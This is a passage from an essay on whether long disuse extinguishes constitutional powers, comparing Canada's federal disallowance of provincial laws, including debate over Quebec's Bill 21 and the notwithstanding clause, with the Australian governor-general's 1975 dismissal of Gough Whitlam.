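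The threat may explain the concessions, but the board was also pressuring the bank's management. *In a spirit of accommodation* (Rangarajan 2018), an article by a former governor, treats relations between the board and management separately from relations with the government. Some of the directors were government officials, so ministers could influence the bank from inside too. The Indian law, unlike the other three, does not require the government to publish a direction or send it to Parliament. Ministers could therefore threaten to use the power without expecting to have to defend an order in Parliament.

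## Constitutional powers after long disuse: Canada and Australia

Canada's federal government has never issued a directive to its central bank, but it has used a similar power over the provinces 112 times. The power, called disallowance, lets the federal cabinet annul a provincial law. The cabinet last used it in 1943, and most constitutional scholars now think the power is dead, although it remains in the constitution. Long disuse cannot fully explain why. When Australia's governor-general dismissed the prime minister in November 1975, no governor-general had done so in almost 75 years, yet the dismissal took effect at once and lasted.

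### How disallowance worked

A provincial bill becomes law when the lieutenant governor, who represents the monarch in the province, assents to it. The lieutenant governor must then send a copy to Ottawa. Under sections 56 and 90 of the Constitution Act, 1867, the federal cabinet, acting formally through the Governor General, can annul the law within a year of receiving the copy. It needs neither a vote in Parliament nor a judge's approval.

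*Original Powers* (Dalwood 2024), an article on the University of Calgary law faculty's blog, lists 65 disallowances between 1867 and 1896, 31 between 1896 and 1920, and 16 between 1920 and 1943. These add up to 112, though some accounts put the total at 121.

In 1868 John A. Macdonald, Canada's first prime minister, said his government would consider annulling a provincial law that was unconstitutional in whole or in part, clashed with a federal law, or harmed the interests of the country as a whole. The justice minister would first try to settle the matter with the province.

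Ottawa often disallowed provincial laws, but the threat of disallowance did little to deter the provinces because they could pass similar laws again. In 1881 Macdonald's government disallowed an Ontario law that let loggers float timber down streams that other people had improved. Ontario kept re-enacting it until Ottawa let it stand in 1884. In the early 1900s British Columbia repeatedly passed laws against Asian immigration, knowing that Ottawa would disallow them, to protest and to show immigrants they were unwelcome. The federal cabinet often took months to respond, so these laws were in force more often than not.

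By the 1930s, the Canadian federal government's power to annul provincial laws looked obsolete. The government had not used it for more than a decade, and Ernest Lapointe, the justice minister, had told Parliament he doubted the government could easily do so. Then Alberta elected a government that wanted to take control of banking, which is a federal responsibility. In August 1937 Lapointe had three Alberta laws annulled. One of them barred anyone from challenging the province's laws in court without the provincial cabinet's permission, which would have made it hard for judges to rule on the other two.

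Alberta argued that the disallowance power no longer existed. Ottawa asked the Supreme Court to rule on that question and on the validity of further Alberta bills, according to LawNow. In 1938 the Court held that the power was still in force and was limited only by the procedural requirements in the constitutional text. Leave to appeal to the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court, was granted in May 1938, but the reports of the Supreme Court of Canada record that the appeal was later withdrawn. The 1938 ruling therefore remains the leading decision on the power.

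Ottawa last annulled a provincial law in 1943, when it rejected an Alberta statute that banned leasing land to "any enemy alien or Hutterite". The Hutterites are a Christian group whose members own property in common. Alberta soon restricted their land purchases again, in laws that no longer mentioned enemy aliens, and Ottawa left those laws in place.

### Requests that Ottawa refused

Opponents of provincial laws kept asking for disallowance. In 1937 Quebec gave itself the power to padlock buildings used to spread communist propaganda. Lapointe refused to annul that law in 1938, a year after he had intervened in Alberta. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1957. In 1959 trade unions asked John Diefenbaker's government to annul Newfoundland laws that had crushed a loggers' union during a strike, but it refused.

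A related power, reservation, lets a lieutenant governor withhold assent from a bill and send it to Ottawa for a decision. Saskatchewan's lieutenant governor did this in 1961 with a bill on mining contracts. He had not consulted Diefenbaker's government, which promptly approved the bill.

In 1977 Pierre Trudeau's government declined to annul Quebec's French-language charter, Bill 101, although Trudeau disliked much of it. The courts struck down parts of it in 1979 and 1988. More recently, Baldwin's *B.C. resident starts petition to enact Federal Disallowance Power* reports that a petitioner in British Columbia asked the federal government to annul Alberta and Saskatchewan laws on transgender people. No federal government has granted a request to annul a provincial law since 1943.

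### Dead or only dormant

A constitutional convention is an unwritten rule that office-holders treat as binding, although courts will not enforce it. In 1981 the Supreme Court of Canada adopted a test for conventions from the British jurist Ivor Jennings. Under this test, a convention requires precedents, a belief among the people involved that a rule bound them, and a good reason for the rule. A minister who leaves a provincial law alone because an election is near sets a precedent of sorts, but he does not act from a belief that a rule binds him. Some of Ottawa's refusals may have been electoral decisions like this, since Lapointe's party needed votes in Quebec much more than in Alberta.

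Desuetude is a stronger claim because it means that the power itself has lost its force. Richard Albert, a constitutional scholar whom Dalwood quotes, says it requires long disuse, a conscious choice not to use the power, and public repudiation of it by political actors. He thinks disallowance meets all three conditions. Ottawa now challenges provincial laws in court or refers them to judges for an opinion instead of disallowing them. Peter Hogg, a leading authority on Canada's constitution, argued that provincial voters should decide whether their government's policies are wise, and that judicial review and modern ideas of democracy leave no room for a federal veto.

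Dalwood replies that politicians have never repudiated the disallowance power in the way Albert's test requires. Constitutional amendments negotiated at Victoria in 1971 would have abolished it, but Quebec rejected them. Ten years later Trudeau again wanted a charter of rights that would bind the provinces. The provinces insisted on a "notwithstanding clause", now section 33 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which lets a legislature protect a law from many Charter rights for five years at a time. Trudeau then withdrew his earlier offer to give up disallowance. On Dalwood's account, the provinces accepted the survival of the federal veto in exchange for the clause.

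The history shows that the governments of 1981 knew about the power and left it in the text, but it is weaker evidence that they expected anyone to use it. Negotiators often leave an old provision alone because they would have to concede something else to remove it. Morton, in *Ottawa’s quiet power grab*, recalls that the western premiers and Quebec feared the Charter as "disallowance in disguise", with federally appointed judges vetoing provincial policies. Premiers with that fear are unlikely to have thought they were agreeing to the use of disallowance itself.

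Dalwood also objects in principle to desuetude, because if disuse can erase a provision, citizens can no longer appeal to the written constitution against the habits of the people in office. *Against Constitution by Convention*, an American article, similarly rejects the view that politicians may amend a constitution through practice. However, its main worry is officials who take powers nobody gave them, whereas Canadian ministers gave a power up. Officials can do less harm by giving up a power than by taking one, although the people whom the power might have protected may disagree.

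The dispute is partly about what "dead" means. In 1981 the Supreme Court remarked that disallowance was still legally available but had, for practical purposes, fallen into disuse. A court would probably still uphold an order annulling a provincial law, because courts do not enforce conventions and none has overruled the 1938 decision. Hogg and Albert claim that the power is dead politically, because no cabinet could bear the political consequences of giving the order.

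### What it would cost to revive disallowance

The best argument for reviving the power concerns laws that the courts cannot strike down. Quebec's Bill 21, passed in 2019, bars teachers, police officers and some other officials from wearing religious symbols at work, and Quebec used the notwithstanding clause to protect it. In November 2026 the Supreme Court upheld nearly all of the law. Since 2019 Saskatchewan, Alberta and Ontario have also used the clause, for laws on transgender youth, back-to-work orders and political advertising, according to CityNews' *Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec’s secularism law* (2026).

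Courts still have some power over such laws. Torys' *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that four of the seven judges thought a court may declare that a protected law infringes rights, although a different majority declined to make that declaration about Bill 21. Such a declaration would leave the law in force. The Court will hear an appeal from Saskatchewan on the subject in March 2027 (Hartery, *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, 2026). All seven judges struck down a rule requiring members of Quebec's legislature to keep their faces uncovered, because the clause does not cover the right to hold elected office.

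Voters are supposed to be the remaining check, since a legislature must renew the protection every five years. Quebec last renewed it in 2024 and must decide again in 2029. But the people who need protection from a provincial majority are often too few to win a provincial election. Dalwood argues that the federal government could act for them with a democratic mandate of its own, because Canadians elect it too.

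The federal cabinet's one-year period for annulling Bill 21 ended long ago, but if Quebec passes a statute in 2029 to renew the law's protection, the cabinet could annul that statute. Bill 21 would then remain law without its protection, and judges could decide whether it violated the Charter. This would be a more modest step than vetoing Quebec's policy, though most people in Quebec would probably disagree.

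In the Bill 21 case, the federal government asked the Court to recognise limits on the notwithstanding clause. Castanet's *Five premiers urge Carney to withdraw court submission on notwithstanding clause* reports that five premiers, including those of Ontario and Quebec, demanded that the government withdraw the argument, which they called a "complete disavowal" of the bargain behind the Charter and a threat to national unity. They were objecting to a legal argument that judges were free to reject. An order from the federal cabinet would give them much more to object to, and even provinces that disliked Quebec's law might join the protest to protect their own legislatures.

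The province could also pass the law again, as Ontario did in the 1880s, and make Ottawa annul it each time. Once the cabinet had annulled one law, opponents of many others would ask it to annul those too. The justice minister received a flood of petitions after the Ontario disallowance of 1881. A federal government can now say that provincial laws are a matter for provincial voters and the courts, but after using the power once, it would have to defend each law it let stand.

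### Australia's blocked budget

Australia's governor-general represents the monarch and normally acts on the advice of ministers. Under section 64 of the constitution, ministers hold office "during the pleasure of the Governor-General", so the governor-general can formally dismiss them. No governor-general dismissed a prime minister from the creation of the federation in 1901 until 1975, although the governor of New South Wales dismissed that state's premier, Jack Lang, in 1932.

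Gough Whitlam's Labor government won elections in 1972 and 1974 but did not control the Senate. In 1975 one Labor senator resigned and another died. By convention, a departing senator's state chose a replacement from the same party. The governments of New South Wales and Queensland broke the convention, and Queensland's choice gave the Opposition the votes it needed to delay the budget.

The Australian constitution lets the Senate refuse to pass a budget, but a government needs the confidence only of the lower house, the House of Representatives. A prime minister can therefore be entitled to govern but lack the money to do so. On 16 October 1975 the Senate deferred the budget bills. Malcolm Fraser, the Opposition leader, said that it would pass them only if the prime minister, Gough Whitlam, called an election for the House. Fraser cited a scandal over ministers' attempts to borrow billions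 of dollars abroad through an unorthodox intermediary. Whitlam refused to let the Senate decide when the House should have an election. The government expected to run short of money around the end of November.

Whitlam was certain that the governor-general, Sir John Kerr, could act only on his advice, and he said so in public. But on the day of the Senate vote, Robert Ellicott, the Opposition's legal spokesman, published an opinion that Kerr could and should dismiss a prime minister who had no budget and would not call an election.

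On 11 November Whitlam went to see Kerr to propose an election for half of the Senate. Kerr handed him a letter of dismissal. The chief justice, Sir Garfield Barwick, had already advised Kerr that he had the power to do this. Fraser was waiting in another room, and Kerr made him caretaker prime minister on condition that he get the budget passed, call an election for both houses and begin no new policies in the meantime.

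Kerr argued that a prime minister who cannot obtain a budget must resign or call an election, and that a governor-general may dismiss one who does neither. His critics answer that the money had not yet run out. Some Opposition senators were uneasy and might have given way within a few weeks. Kerr also did not warn Whitlam that he was considering dismissal. A warning might have persuaded Whitlam to call an election himself, but a prime minister could also ask the Queen to replace the governor-general, and Kerr feared that Whitlam would. Because Kerr kept his intention secret, the threat of dismissal could not influence Whitlam's decisions.

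### Why the dismissal stood

Whitlam still had a majority in the House, which voted 64 to 54 that afternoon for a motion of no confidence in Fraser and asked Kerr to recall Whitlam. By then Fraser had got the budget through the Senate, with the help of Labor senators who had not yet heard of the dismissal. Kerr dissolved Parliament before he received the Speaker, who was bringing the House's request.

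The Speaker then wrote to the Queen. Her private secretary, Sir Martin Charteris, replied that the constitution gave these powers to the governor-general and that it would not be proper for her to intervene. Officials obeyed Fraser. Bob Hawke, who led both the trade union movement and the Labor Party's organisation, discouraged a general strike, and Whitlam concentrated on the election campaign.

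On 13 December Fraser's coalition won 91 of the 127 seats in the House. The result did not settle whether Kerr had been right, because voters were also angry about inflation, unemployment and the loans scandal. But it gave Fraser a mandate that did not depend on Kerr. Kerr had used his power to send the dispute to the voters quickly, and his opponents could lawfully remove Fraser by winning the election. If Kerr had left Fraser in office without an election, the House and the unions would have had far more reason to resist.

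### What the palace letters added

Kerr wrote regularly to Charteris before and after the dismissal. The National Archives of Australia treated the letters as private until the historian Jenny Hocking won a High Court case in May 2020. The archives published more than 200 of them that July.

On the day of the dismissal, Kerr wrote that he had not told the palace in advance because he thought it better for the Queen not to know. The letters therefore do not support the claim that she ordered it, but they show that Kerr and Charteris had discussed a possible dismissal for months. A week before it, Charteris told Kerr that the reserve powers existed but that he should use them only at the very end, when there was no other course. In October they had discussed what would happen if Whitlam asked the Queen to remove Kerr. Charteris wrote that she would take it badly but would in the end have to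 follow her prime minister's advice.

Hocking thinks the correspondence encouraged Kerr, and that the palace should have told him to take his concerns to Whitlam. Buckingham Palace said the letters confirmed that the Queen had played no part in the decision. Both readings have some support, because Kerr could have found reassurance in Charteris's replies if he was looking for it, but they did not instruct him to act. The letters show that the palace did not regard the power as having lapsed through disuse in 1975.

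### How the power stood afterwards

Kerr suffered for his decision. Crowds heckled him wherever he appeared, and he resigned in 1977 and lived abroad for several years. Later governors-general may remember how he was treated as clearly as they remember that he succeeded.

Australians changed very little of the law that had made the crisis possible. In a 1977 referendum they required a departing senator's replacement to come from the same party, which turned the broken convention into law. The Senate can still block a budget, and the governor-general can still dismiss a prime minister. In 1999 voters rejected a proposal to make Australia a republic, but even that would have given the new president the governor-general's reserve powers, subject to the existing conventions.

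Since 1975, no Senate has forced a government to choose between an election and running out of money. Oppositions may have held back because they saw how much bitterness this caused in 1975, or because they seldom had both the votes and the motive. The absence of another dismissal is therefore poor evidence that the power to dismiss a government has weakened. Prime ministers now know that a governor-general might dismiss them, which Whitlam did not believe.

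### When disuse destroys a power

The two powers went unused for different reasons. Ottawa received many requests to annul provincial laws that it plainly disliked, and turned them down. In Australia, the opposition threatened to block the budget in 1974, but Whitlam resolved the problem by calling an election himself. Before the 1975 crisis, no federal dispute had involved a prime minister who could get neither a budget nor a compromise and still refused to call an election.

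Canada and Australia also differed in how people relied on the powers staying unused. Canadian provinces have built decades of policy on the expectation that Ottawa will leave their laws to voters and judges, and politicians of all the main parties share that expectation. In Australia, Whitlam relied on his own view of the governor-general's role, but because Fraser and Ellicott openly rejected that view, it was too weak to count as a convention.

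Canada's courts also took over most of the work of disallowance, with better procedures and published reasons. No Australian institution could have taken over Kerr's role in the same way. Judges would not order the Senate to pass a budget. An election could have ended the deadlock, but Whitlam would not advise one for the House.

These cases support the view that disuse destroys a power when clear occasions for it arise and its holder declines on principle to use it, the people affected come to rely on this, and another institution takes over its function. If no clear occasion has arisen, even a very old power may still work. By this test, disuse has destroyed the power of disallowance over ordinary provincial laws. This is less certain for laws under the notwithstanding clause, because the courts have only partly replaced disallowance there.

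The notwithstanding clause is an awkward case for the test. Provinces other than Quebec seldom used it in the Charter's first three decades, and they let many court rulings stand that they could have overridden. *The Desuetude of the Notwithstanding Clause* (Albert, 2018) applied to the clause the same term Albert had used for disallowance, and discussed how to revive it. Within a few years several provinces were using it, and in 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Quebec's use. An observer who applied the test in 2018 could easily have declared the power dead shortly before its revival, and perhaps every disused power looks dead until someone has a strong enough reason to use it.

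One can reply that Quebec had used the notwithstanding clause extensively, and that courts could never replace a power meant to overrule them. Both points are fair, but they are easier to see now than in 2018. The test is more reliable for judging the political consequences of a revival than for proving that one is impossible. A province that revives the clause answers mainly to its own voters, many of whom may support the law, whereas a federal cabinet that revived disallowance would face a hostile province and probably several others, all able to pass the same law again.
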